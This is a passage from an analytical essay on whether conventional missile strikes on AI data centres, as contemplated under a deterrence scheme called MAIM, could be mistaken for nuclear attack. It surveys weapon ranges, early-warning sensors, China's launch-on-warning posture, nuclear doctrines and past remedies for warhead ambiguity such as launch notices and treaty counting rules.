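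Where a company builds its data centres can greatly affect which states are able to attack them. Iran hit three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones, though it could not have reached one in Virginia. Since 2025, American companies have agreed to build much larger AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where power is cheap and governments are eager to pay. Compute that moves there comes within reach of states that could not otherwise threaten the American AI effort.

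China could also reach American compute built abroad. Its regional missiles can't reach the American mainland, but Japan, South-East Asia and the Gulf are all within range of the DF-26. The host countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, which might make an attack seem less dangerous to order. But China buys a great deal of oil from the Gulf states and has worked hard at good relations with them, so a strike there would mean attacking its own suppliers to destroy only part of its rival's compute.

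The host's defences matter as well as the owner's. The Emirates have two batteries of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, and Saudi Arabia has one. Both countries used a large share of their interceptors in the war with Iran. The United States, which would normally resupply them, expects to need three years or more to refill its own stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors.

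Striking American compute sites abroad would still be a poor way to disable the American effort, because most American compute is in the United States. Unless companies move a large part of their AI training abroad, such an attack would be closer to punishment than to denial.

Some Chinese companies rent AI chips in data centres in other countries, partly because American export rules limit what they can buy at home. The United States has little reason to bomb those data centres, because the chips are mostly American designs and Washington can press the owners to cut off the Chinese customers.

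The table lists the main weapons. Many of the figures are public estimates, and the stock figures show what remained after the fighting of spring 2026.

| State and weapon | Range | Rough numbers | Also nuclear? | Reaches the rival's interior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Dark Eagle, Conventional Prompt Strike | 2,800 km | 8 per Army battery; 24 planned by 2028 | No | China: yes, from Japan, the Philippines or ships, but only a few sites |
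| US: Tomahawk | 1,600 km | About 2,100 | Not now | China: the east, not the far west |
| US: JASSM | Over 800 km for the current version | About 3,300 | No | China: only if the aircraft penetrates air defences |
| US: B-2 and B-52 bombers | Intercontinental | About 20 and 75 | Yes | China: yes for the B-2, at high risk |
| China: DF-17 | 1,500–2,000 km | Part of a regional force of thousands | Mainly conventional | US: no |
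| China: DF-26 | 4,000 km | Part of the same force | Yes | US: no, but Guam |
| China: DF-27 | 5,000–8,000 km | No public figure | Probably | US: the west coast and north-west at most |
| Russia: Kh-101 and Kalibr | 1,500 km to well over 2,000 km | Hundreds, with steady production | Yes | US: in part, from aircraft or submarines |
| Russia: Oreshnik | Up to about 5,500 km | Few | Yes | Europe: yes; US: no |
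| Britain and France: cruise missiles | 250–1,600 km | Hundreds | No | Russia: only the west |
| India: BrahMos | Several hundred km | No public figure | No | China: only border regions |
| Israel: strike aircraft with tankers | Over 1,600 km | Hundreds of aircraft | Possibly | Iran: yes, dozens of sites |
| Iran: missiles and attack drones | Up to about 2,000 km | Thousands | No | US: no, but American data centres in the Gulf |

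## Could the attacked state tell it from a nuclear attack?

The weapons in that table would leave very different traces on the victim's sensors. No sensor can detect what is inside a warhead in flight, so warning officers have to infer the payload from the type of missile, the launch location, the number launched and where they seem to be heading. The attacker's choice of weapon largely determines how good that inference can be.

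### What warning sensors can detect

Ballistic missiles are the easiest to follow. A satellite picks up the infrared light of the burning rocket within a minute or two. After the motor burns out, ground radars track the coasting warhead and can work out the rest of its path from a few measurements. *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (Bunn and Manzo, 2011), a US National Defense University paper, cites a Bush administration official who said Russia could locate a missile's aim point to within tens of miles.

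Having both satellites and radars also protects against false alarms. American officials use the term "dual phenomenology" for the rule that a warning counts only when more than one kind of sensor confirms it.

Gliders largely escape those radars because they fly so low, at 30 to 40 km according to figures Acton gave at the Carnegie Moscow Center in 2013. Because the Earth curves, a ground radar can't see an object at an altitude of 35 km until it comes within about 700 km, whereas a warhead coasting several hundred kilometres up comes into view more than 2,000 km away. The glider can also turn, so its heading at launch is a poor guide to its destination. A sensitive enough satellite might track the infrared glow of its hot skin, but one designed to spot rocket plumes may not.

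A subsonic cruise missile may go undetected until it explodes. It has no large rocket plume, and it flies low enough for hills and the horizon to hide it from most ground radars even if it is not stealthy. That makes it the least likely of these weapons to cause a panic before it lands. As Bunn and Manzo point out, a country can't mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one if it can't detect the missiles before they land.

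### How long the victim would have

Dark Eagle has a reported range of 1,725 miles. At one mile a second, the slowest speed the Congressional Research Service gives for hypersonic weapons, a missile would cover that distance in about 29 minutes. At two miles a second, it would take about 14 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 550 miles an hour would take a little over three hours, although a Tomahawk could not fly that far.

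| Weapon | Can satellites detect the launch? | Can warning radars track it? | Can the victim tell where it will land? | Time over 1,725 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Yes | Yes, for much of the flight | To within tens of miles | 14 to 29 minutes |
| Boost-glide weapon | Yes | Only near the end | Very late, if at all | 14 to 29 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | Probably not | Perhaps not | Probably not | About 3 hours |

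Fast weapons are the ones that satellites are sure to detect, and they leave the attacked state the least time to think. Since speed matters little against a data centre, an attacker that wanted above all to avoid having its strike mistaken for a nuclear attack would use slow missiles rather than hypersonic ones.

### Warhead, destination and target

Warhead ambiguity is worst when a country uses the same missile for nuclear and conventional warheads. A conventional Trident would leave the same submarine as a nuclear Trident and fly the same path. Gliders would be a little easier to tell apart. Bunn and Manzo reasoned that the United States would fire them from different places and on a different trajectory from its nuclear missiles, so another country could recognise them as conventional weapons. This works only if the other country believes that the United States never arms them with nuclear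 warheads. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov, speaking alongside Acton in Moscow, worried that gliders might carry nuclear warheads and that Russia might answer a conventional one with a nuclear weapon. Russia's own Avangard glider can carry a nuclear warhead, which gives Russian officers a reason to suspect that American gliders might too.

Destination ambiguity is uncertainty about which country a weapon is heading for. A Dark Eagle fired from Japan could reach China, North Korea or the Russian Far East, and all three governments have nuclear weapons. Russia might detect the launch by satellite and then have to wait to learn whether the glider was heading for its territory. A strike on Chinese AI could therefore frighten a country that was not involved.

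Even a victim that knows a weapon is heading for its territory may not know whether the target is a missile silo, a command post or a data centre. This target ambiguity is probably the most important doubt in the AI case, because the attacker's claim to restraint rests entirely on aiming at computers. Predicting a ballistic missile's impact point to within tens of miles would resolve the doubt only if nothing more sensitive than the data centre lay within that distance. With a glider, the victim might not know the target until the last minutes.

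Bunn and Manzo thought the conventional Trident less likely than the glider to provoke a nuclear launch out of uncertainty about its target, because Russia or China, with functioning radars, could at least see what an incoming Trident was aimed at. Many people in Washington assumed the reverse. The weapon the United States has since fielded is a glider.

### Misjudgements before launch

Before an attack large enough to disable its AI effort, the target state would have weeks to worry about whether the weapons were nuclear. Acton (2020) argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that such doubts may be more dangerous before launch than after it, partly because governments have time to act on them. The state could mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative).

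Governments have mistaken nuclear weapons for conventional ones and have also suspected nuclear weapons where there were none. In 1962 the CIA spotted Soviet coastal cruise missiles in Cuba but judged them all conventional. About eighty had nuclear warheads, and American invasion plans seriously underestimated the defences as a result. During the 1973 Middle East war, American officials wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This helped bring on an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to start one too. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a show of conventional strength. The B-1B can no longer carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea called one flight a "nuclear bomb dropping drill".

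An American build-up against Chinese AI sites would risk the same mistakes. According to Acton, every American aircraft with a nuclear mission can also fly conventional missions, and the Air Force does not keep the two roles apart. Chinese intelligence officers who watched B-2s prepare to take off would have no good way to tell whether the bombs on board were nuclear. They can now be fairly sure that a Tomahawk is conventional, but they will be less sure if the United States puts nuclear-armed cruise missiles back on its ships or submarines, which Acton noted it was seeking to do.

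China might respond by sending out its mobile missiles and fitting warheads, and Washington could mistake this for preparation to fire. The United States could do as much harm by destroying nuclear missiles that it believed were conventional. Before or during the attack, American planners would want to destroy the DF-26 launchers that threaten Guam, and these can fire either kind.

Acton wrote in 2020 that misjudging after launch whether a weapon was nuclear had been "only a theoretical possibility", with the probable exception of Hiroshima, where the Japanese presumably took the bomber for a conventional one. Russia has since fired dual-capable missiles at Ukraine, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to fire back, so these attacks could not test the danger Acton had in mind.

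### China's new ability to reply before impact

Acton gave another reason to worry less about the period after launch. He wrote that only the United States and Russia could begin a nuclear response before incoming weapons exploded. If so, a Chinese government under attack might be frightened and confused, but it would learn whether the warheads were nuclear before it could begin a nuclear response.

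This is probably no longer true. An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that a Chinese white paper had mentioned improving "strategic early warning" for nuclear forces for the first time. Korda (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that, according to American intelligence, Chinese satellites can now detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the warning in time for China to launch before the first warhead lands. The Pentagon compares this to launch on warning, and Korda says it resembles the American and Russian systems.

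Other analysts broadly agree. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, judges that China is likely adopting such a posture. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, thinks China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about the change in its doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that China has 620 warheads and has built some 320 new silos since 2020. Zhang attributes the build-up mainly to fear that American attacks and missile defences could leave China unable to strike back. An American missile aimed at a Chinese data centre would therefore reach a country that has spent years preparing for an American attempt to disarm it.

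A glider could leave Chinese leaders little time to assess an attack. If it flew 1,725 miles at an average of one mile a second and the alert took four minutes, they would have 25 minutes left. If they insisted on confirmation by radar, as the American rule requires, even a radar close to the target would not detect the glider until about seven minutes before impact. At two miles a second, radar would give them between three and four minutes. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists expects that a Chinese launch-on-warning posture would allow only "a couple of minutes" for deliberation.

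The same lack of radar confirmation might hold Chinese leaders back. If satellites indicated a launch but radars showed nothing, a careful commander could reasonably suspect a satellite fault. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether its members would hold back, and they may not know either.

It is also unclear how much of China's force could fire that quickly. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos, but Korda's team has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had fitted only about 24 warheads to missiles in peacetime. Cheng expects Xi Jinping, who has repeatedly purged the missile force, to reserve the launch decision for himself. This would make an unauthorised launch less likely, but somebody would have to find and brief Xi within those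 few minutes.

The change also strains China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Firing on warning, rather than waiting for explosions that would show whether the attack was nuclear, means judging the warheads while they are still in the air. China would break its promise if it mistook conventional warheads for nuclear ones.

### What the nuclear powers say about non-nuclear attack

China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and it repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear reply to a conventional strike on Chinese data centres, however large. Some Chinese military writers have hedged it. Cheng describes a 2004 textbook for the missile force, which lists situations that might justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks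 on nuclear and energy infrastructure, political and economic centres, and large cities. A campaign against AI sites and the power stations that feed them could fit that description.

The textbook recommends nuclear threats in these situations, while upholding no first use and the authority of the top leadership. Gregory Kulacki, formerly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the passage may be a bluff meant to discourage conventional attack. Cheng finds it hard to imagine China even making a nuclear threat over anything less than a nuclear attack or an urgent danger to the regime's survival. But MAIM's proponents say that losing the race to superintelligence could be such a danger. According to most accounts, China's leaders do not yet share this view, but if they did, they might see the destruction of their AI effort as the same kind of danger.

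Russia makes no comparable promise. The doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory, whatever they carry. It also allows nuclear use in response to a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons across the border, or an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Ukraine fired American-made ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia on the day Putin approved the doctrine and has sent large numbers of drones across the border since, but Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. The doctrine seems to describe what Moscow wants others to fear more than what it would automatically do. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so nobody in Moscow could mistake its missiles for nuclear ones.

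American presidents have also kept open the option of answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Bunn and Manzo note that the Obama administration, in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, refused to reserve nuclear weapons for answering nuclear attacks, at least when the attacker was a nuclear power. The 2018 review gave examples of non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response, including attacks on civilian infrastructure and warning systems. A Chinese missile strike on dozens of American data centres could qualify.

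*Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026) relays an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, is drafting a strategy with more choices for using smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapons. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley have asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans immediately, according to *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026).

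### The argument from small salvos

Supporters of prompt strike have long replied that a leader who sees a few missiles coming has strong reason to wait. *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (Scheber, Schneider and colleagues, 2012), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, questions what Moscow would gain from a hasty response that guaranteed nuclear war. A few warheads could not destroy Russia's ability to retaliate, so it would lose little by waiting to find out whether they were nuclear.

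Their reasoning fits a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the incoming missiles are nuclear. Let L be what the victim loses by waiting if they are, mostly weapons and command posts that it can no longer use, and let W be what it loses by starting a nuclear war over a conventional attack. Firing at once makes sense only if pL is greater than (1 − p)W, so that

p > W/(W + L).

If W is 100 and L is only 5 because a handful of missiles could do little damage, the victim's leader would need to be more than 95% sure that they were nuclear. If the attack might wipe out the whole force, L is also 100 and anything above 50% is enough. No leader would do this calculation in a crisis, but it shows why the size of the salvo matters so much to the argument.

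History supports the advocates. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the alarm on to his superiors. The radars showed nothing, and Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket came from a direction that Russian planners associated with an American first strike. Boris Yeltsin activated the nuclear briefcase to consult military advisers, but Russia did nothing more. Scheber and colleagues also describe a 1972 Soviet exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev was asked to press a button that would launch dummy warheads. He turned pale and repeatedly asked for assurance that it was only an exercise.

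Bunn and Manzo make the same case more cautiously. They think Russia's nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack and that China's were becoming able to, so both governments could "ride out" a small, ambiguous launch. But they warn that the risk might be unacceptable during a US-China crisis over Taiwan, even if the missile was aimed at terrorists in another country.

Almost all of this reasoning concerns missiles bound for a third country. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, supported prompt strike weapons in a 2008 study but found it hard to imagine any case in which using them against Russia or China would be worth the risk. It also said, however, that a nuclear reply was "surely" less likely after a conventional attack on those countries than after a nuclear one. The analyst Joshua Pollack answered that this standard could justify almost anything.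 So the weapons' strongest advocates had mostly set aside the kind of use that a strike on Chinese AI would involve.

### Dozens of targets at once

A campaign against fifty sites with 1,000 missiles would involve about three missiles for each of the 320 new silos that Zhang counts. But Chinese satellites would probably detect only the rockets, and the US Army expects to have no more than 24 Dark Eagle rockets ready to fire by 2028. Air-defence radars might later pick up some of the cruise missiles, a few at a time. At least at first, Chinese commanders could therefore see something quite like the small attack that the advocates describe, with too few missiles to destroy the silos.

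A small number of missiles is much weaker evidence against a nuclear attack if the target might be the country's leaders. A handful of accurate weapons could kill them or cut them off from their forces. Arbatov said in 2013 that Russia would regard gliders as ideal for such a "decapitation" strike, because they leave so little time to react. In China only the top leaders can order a launch, so it has at least as much reason to worry. Petrov's reasoning that an attacker would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles holds if the attacker has to destroy hundreds of silos, but a few missiles might be enough to start one by killing the head of state.

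American policy may also be undermining the rule. Petrov could assume that a nuclear attack would be enormous. If the Pentagon adopts a strategy that gives more weight to limited nuclear use, an attacked state could more easily mistake a few incoming missiles for nuclear ones. The United States could face the same problem. The Pentagon believes that China is probably seeking warheads with a yield below ten kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that the DF-26 would be well suited to carrying them. American officers who saw a few DF-26s heading for Guam could not rule out that they were nuclear.

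MAIM's proponents expect cyberattacks to come before any missile, but a country planning to disarm China would also begin by attacking its networks and power supply. If Chinese leaders saw their computers failing and then received a satellite alert of a missile launch, they could read it as either a strike on their AI projects or the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

However, a large campaign would be slow, which could help the victim tell that it was not nuclear. If the first hundred warheads to hit data centres were all conventional, the victim would have good evidence about the next hundred. An attacker could exploit this by opening with cruise missiles and holding back any weapons that satellites can see. The victim would then be less likely to mistake the attack for a nuclear one, but still could, because the evidence would come mixed with reports of other damage. An American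 strike deep inside China, for example, would almost certainly have to hit the country's defences too.

### AI sites entangled with nuclear forces

To clear the way for its bombers, the United States would attack China's air defences, which is also how a country trying to destroy China's nuclear weapons would start. Chinese commanders who could no longer monitor their airspace could not tell whether the bombers were heading for a data centre or a missile silo field. Strategists use the term "entanglement" for cases where an attack on conventional forces also threatens nuclear ones, or seems to.

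Geography makes the two kinds of attack harder to tell apart. China has put its new silos in three desert fields in the north and west, and its government has encouraged companies to build data centres in the western provinces. A ballistic missile aimed at a data centre could appear to be aimed at a silo tens of miles away. A glider could cause the same confusion between sites much farther apart, because as it crosses the coast it could still be heading for either.

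Some data centres may also matter directly to the nuclear forces. Governments increasingly use AI to sift intelligence, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified their attacks on Amazon by citing its support for the American military. By the logic of MAIM, the AI projects most worth bombing are those about to yield a decisive military advantage, and these are also the most likely to be working for the armed forces. If the same buildings helped to process warning data or carry military communications, destroying them would look like, and in practice amount to, an attempt to blind the country.

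The United States and China may not notice the same dangers. Cheng cites the political scientist David Logan, who suggests that American analysts tend to see China's mixing of nuclear and conventional forces as deliberate, while Chinese analysts often do not. Washington might therefore see a threat in an arrangement that Beijing considers a convenience. Acton reports that China has separate brigades for its nuclear and conventional missiles, which should help tell them apart, but that their deployment areas may overlap.

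Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, an Atlantic Council paper, think this line of argument is exaggerated. Its central idea, "use it or lose it", is that a leader who fears losing nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma because leaders nearly always have other options, such as waiting. If they are right, L in the rule above would be small even when many weapons were at risk. They also find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which dual-capable weapons led anyone to choose nuclear escalation.

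Events since they wrote mostly support their view. Ukraine destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 without provoking a nuclear response. The month before, India fired conventional missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile was nuclear. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

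That is probably the closest thing to a real test, and Pakistan showed restraint. But the attack was brief, and Pakistan had almost no time to do anything but wait. China would have more time, with satellites to warn it and missiles ready to launch, and the attack would last for days.

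## The proposed remedies for ambiguity and what became of them

Congress began asking in 2003, when the Pentagon defined the prompt strike mission, whether other countries might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress required the Air Force to report on how other countries might interpret the launch of a missile carrying a conventional glider. A year later, Congress barred the Air Force from putting any weapon on the glider, and indicated that it might lift the ban once the United States had negotiated safeguards with other countries. The United States never negotiated them, but it now has conventional gliders in service.

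Planners preferred remedies they could carry out alone, by changing where a missile was based or how it flew. Most remedies that needed another government's consent were never put into practice.

### Conventional warheads on Trident missiles

In 2006 the Navy proposed the Conventional Trident Modification, the quickest route to a prompt strike weapon. Each of the 12 missile submarines on patrol would have carried two Trident missiles with four conventional warheads apiece, alongside 22 Tridents with nuclear warheads. Only four submarines at a time would have been within range of their targets, so a president would have had eight conventional missiles available.

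An observer could not have told one of those eight from a nuclear Trident, so the Bush administration planned to brief Moscow and Beijing on what the missiles were for. This did not reassure Vladimir Putin, who warned in his annual address in May 2006 that launching such a missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear counterattack.

Congress refused most of the $127 million the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2007. For fiscal 2008 it refused to pay for testing, building or deploying the missile, and put $100 million into a general account for other prompt strike technologies. Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, the senators who led the subcommittee on defence spending, said opponents thought the Trident option posed "the most difficult challenges of ambiguity".

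The National Research Council's *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008) disagreed. Its committee of scientists and former officials had advised Congress in 2007 to pay for tests but hold back money for production. By 2008 the committee wanted enough funding for early deployment if the tests succeeded, partly because the United States and Russia had tracked hundreds of ballistic missile launches over the years and could work out where such missiles were going.

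Congress rejected the conventional Trident before anyone could find out whether the briefings would work. Acton calls this a rare case of lawmakers blocking a new weapon because of the risk of escalation. The committee's argument also offers little reassurance in the AI case. A Russian officer who saw a Trident heading for Afghanistan could tell that Russia was not the target, but a Chinese officer who saw one heading for China would have only an American promise that the warhead was not nuclear.

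### Separate bases and a different flight path

The Air Force tried to design a weapon that other countries' warning officers could tell apart from a nuclear missile. Its Conventional Strike Missile would have stood at Vandenberg in California or Cape Canaveral in Florida, at sites without the equipment to store or handle nuclear warheads and far from the inland silos that hold nuclear missiles. It would also have flown a path that no American nuclear missile takes. The rocket would have climbed to only about 500,000 feet (150 km), whereas a nuclear missile on a normal long-range path rises above 1,000 km, and then released a glider that could steer around countries that were not involved.

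This signal was less clear than it sounds because the Air Force planned to build the rocket from three stages of the Peacekeeper, a retired nuclear missile that had carried ten warheads. The Air Force also test-fires its Minuteman nuclear missiles, without their warheads, from Vandenberg, so a launch from there could have looked to some observers like a nuclear missile.

The glider, the HTV-2, failed both of its test flights. In April 2010 controllers lost contact with the first vehicle nine minutes after lift-off, on a flight meant to last half an hour and cover 4,100 nautical miles. In August 2011 the second reached about twenty times the speed of sound before controllers lost contact, and it came down in the ocean. General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, had hoped to have one missile on alert and two spares by 2012. In its 2014 budget the Pentagon requested only $2 million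 for the glider.

The Conventional Strike Missile failed for technical reasons, and nobody learned whether separate bases would have convinced Russia that the missiles were non-nuclear. Even a working glider would have created a new ambiguity. In *Silver Bullet?* (2013), Acton argued that gliding tends to reduce doubt about the warhead but makes every other escalation risk worse because the destination is unpredictable. He thought that doubt about the warhead was not the biggest escalation risk in a conflict with Russia or China, although Congress focused almost entirely on it.

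Butterworth (2015), in *Minuteman for the Joint Fight*, suspects that the lawmakers who steered money towards gliders opposed prompt strike altogether. Gliders were the option furthest from completion, and Russia had no obvious reason to worry less about a weapon it couldn't track. Whatever the lawmakers' motives, the money sustained glider research until the Pentagon had a glider that flew.

### Shorter range and no nuclear version

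In 2012 the Pentagon dropped the word "global" from the programme's name and allowed it to consider missiles of intermediate range. *Conventional Prompt Strike* (2012), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is subtitled "A New Name for the Same Old (Bad) Idea".

The change suited a smaller, cone-shaped glider that the Army had been developing as a fallback. It had flown 2,400 miles from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands in November 2011. In a second test in 2014, controllers destroyed the rocket four seconds after launch, but a version sized for submarines succeeded in 2017. Dark Eagle and the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike both use the glider's successor.

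General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American officer, argued that these missiles would be harder to mistake for nuclear ones. They use a rocket that has never carried a nuclear warhead, and they have a different launch profile and a flatter path than a Trident. The United States also fires them from within the region rather than from its own heartland. Most importantly, it has built no nuclear version of the glider. A Chinese officer who recognised the missile and believed there was no nuclear version would conclude that the warhead was conventional.

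This is the one remedy that reached service, but the Pentagon adopted it mainly because the HTV-2 had failed, budgets were shrinking, and planners had turned their attention to Asia, rather than to prevent misreadings. It is also only a partial remedy. Acton reports that Russian officials and experts expect future American gliders to be able to carry nuclear warheads, whatever Washington says. Because of their shorter range, the missiles must also be launched closer to their targets, which leaves the other side less time to think.

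The Navy may add to the ambiguity. It intends to put the gliders on Virginia-class attack submarines, which now carry only conventional weapons. If the planned nuclear cruise missile goes on the same submarines, as Acton thought possible, a launch from one of them will no longer be enough to show that the weapon is conventional.

By then Congress had stopped resisting. Russia and China were testing gliders of their own, and in the defence act for fiscal 2018 Congress told the Pentagon to aim for an early version of the weapons by September 2022. It still asked for a report with a plan to deal with "potential risks of ambiguity", which fifteen years earlier had been a reason to refuse the weapons.

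### Launch notices, hotlines and shared warning data

The 2008 committee did not expect design alone to resolve the ambiguity. According to Bunn and Manzo, it suggested that the United States announce launches, exchange data, take part in a joint warning centre, and let foreign officers observe exercises and inspect the missiles. The Congressional Research Service describes a hotline reserved for conventional launches, which Washington could use to say that a missile was not nuclear and not headed for Russia.

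Some of these remedies already exist for nuclear missiles. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A 1988 agreement requires each to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the launch area and the expected impact area. The agreement is separate from the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, and Russia said it would keep to it even after suspending its participation in the last of those treaties. Russia also used such a channel to warn the United States about half an hour before it first fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

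The United States and Russia shared warning data for only one winter. At the end of 1999, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado, watching for false alarms that the millennium computer bug might cause. Six months later, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would see data from each other's warning systems. It never opened, because the two governments could not agree on tax and legal liability.

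Advance notice helps only if it reaches the right people. Norway told Russia about its 1995 research rocket weeks ahead, but the message did not reach the radar officers.

Most of these arrangements are also with Russia, whereas a threat against Chinese AI would call for arrangements with China. The committee concentrated on Russia because, in 2008, no other nuclear power could detect and track an American launch. China now can. It has a launch-notice agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it did tell Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but the Chinese minister declined to talk when the American defence secretary tried to call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

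Governments have therefore adopted this remedy in part. For tests, it works fairly well between the United States and Russia, and hardly at all between the United States and China. No government has built it into its attack plans. The Congressional Research Service explains that this would be hard because the case for prompt strike assumes a war may start with little warning, leaving no time to consult anyone. A government surprised by the launch might respond before it received the reassuring call.

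Bunn and Manzo wanted American officials to decide in advance which circumstances would make a launch too dangerous, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a war about to break out between two nuclear powers. This would be easy to adopt because it needs nobody's consent. Any such list would probably include a strike on Chinese AI.

### Inspections and treaty limits

Governments find a promise easier to believe when they can check it. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Russian negotiators had first tried to ban conventional warheads on those missiles. The Americans refused, but agreed that a long-range ballistic missile with a conventional warhead would count towards the limits as if it were nuclear. Obama administration officials accepted the rule because inspectors would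 find it nearly impossible to tell conventionally armed missiles from nuclear ones.

The rule addressed Russia's worry that the United States might put nuclear warheads on its "conventional" missiles and break the limits, but it did not help anyone identify a missile in flight. Twenty-four conventional Tridents with 96 warheads would have used up only about 3% of the American allowance of launchers and 6% of the warheads.

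The treaty counted a land-based missile only if it had a range above 5,500 km and followed a ballistic path for most of its flight. The administration held that the Conventional Strike Missile, a glide weapon, would not follow such a path and so would not count. Russia could object in a joint commission, but the United States did not have to wait for the outcome before deploying the weapon. The treaty therefore covered only the kind of conventional missile that Russia could track. Russia's nuclear Avangard glider did count, because it rides on a missile that the treaty already covered, and Russian officers showed it to American inspectors in 2019.

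The inspections did show that two rivals can check a warhead in peacetime without giving away its design. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, and they could use radiation detectors to confirm a host's claim that an object was not nuclear. But a check is valid only for the day it happens, because crews could change the warhead afterwards.

New START adopted treaty counting in part, but only for weapons the United States then chose not to build. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China never belonged to it.

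Butterworth had proposed a much more drastic use of inspections, in which the United States would put conventional warheads on all its Minuteman missiles, the whole of its land-based nuclear force. It would confirm the change through public declarations, private notices and visits by inspectors. Any missile launched from an American silo would then be conventional, whatever its path. The country would have given up 400 deployed nuclear warheads and relied on submarines and bombers for nuclear deterrence.

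That would have been a far clearer signal than a handful of special missiles, but Butterworth also wanted to keep the option of putting the nuclear warheads back. He thought that the United States could not do this quickly or secretly, and that relations would have to be terrible before it tried. But relations would be that bad during a bombing campaign against another nuclear power's AI projects. Butterworth also noted in 2015 that China had shown no public interest in detecting foreign launches, which is no longer true. Nobody tried the idea, and the Air Force is developing a new nuclear missile, the Sentinel, to replace the Minuteman.

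### Acton's proposals of 2020

By 2020 Acton had given up on persuading nuclear powers to abandon dual-capable weapons and proposed more modest measures. The most ambitious was an agreement among the United States, China and Russia not to acquire intercontinental missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. No nuclear power seemed to have such a missile at the time. Acton expected Russia and China to want them more than the United States did, and thought the United States might have to offer something else in exchange.

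The three governments made no such agreement, and China has since fielded the DF-27, which can probably carry either kind.

Acton also proposed that the three countries declare, publicly or privately, whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or both. The United States already reveals most of this about its own forces, but mainly to justify budgets to Congress, and Acton questions how much Russia and China believe it. Nobody has tried exchanging such declarations.

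Acton proposed private talks about existing differences between countries' nuclear and conventional weapons, such as whether their nuclear missiles travel with different support vehicles. He did not go as far as asking countries to deploy the two kinds of weapons separately. Russia and China might refuse even these talks, because the United States could use what they disclosed to hunt their nuclear missiles. Acton therefore thought the talks might have to be part of a wider deal on the safety of their nuclear forces.

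Two suggestions did not require another country's cooperation. Under the first, a team including civilian strategists and intelligence officers would give the defence secretary a formal assessment of the risk of misinterpretation before any strike with or against dual-capable weapons. Under the second, the United States could announce in a crisis that none of its aircraft had nuclear weapons on board, and repeat this for as long as it was true. The announcements would be easy to make and might help, but if they stopped, a rival would infer that the aircraft might be carrying nuclear weapons.

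Acton gave several reasons why governments were unlikely to do much of this. Building one missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead is cheaper than building a separate missile for each. People tend to treat very small risks as zero, and procurement offices can't weigh the savings against nuclear war because nobody can put a dollar figure on it. In the American government, such ideas would naturally come from the State Department, which doesn't decide which weapons the Pentagon buys. The danger is also invisible in peacetime, when officials choose weapons and write plans.

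### Warning the state under attack

Most of these remedies were meant to reassure a state that was not the missile's target. Under MAIM, the state needing reassurance would be the target, and the information that helped it recognise the strike as non-nuclear would also help it prepare.

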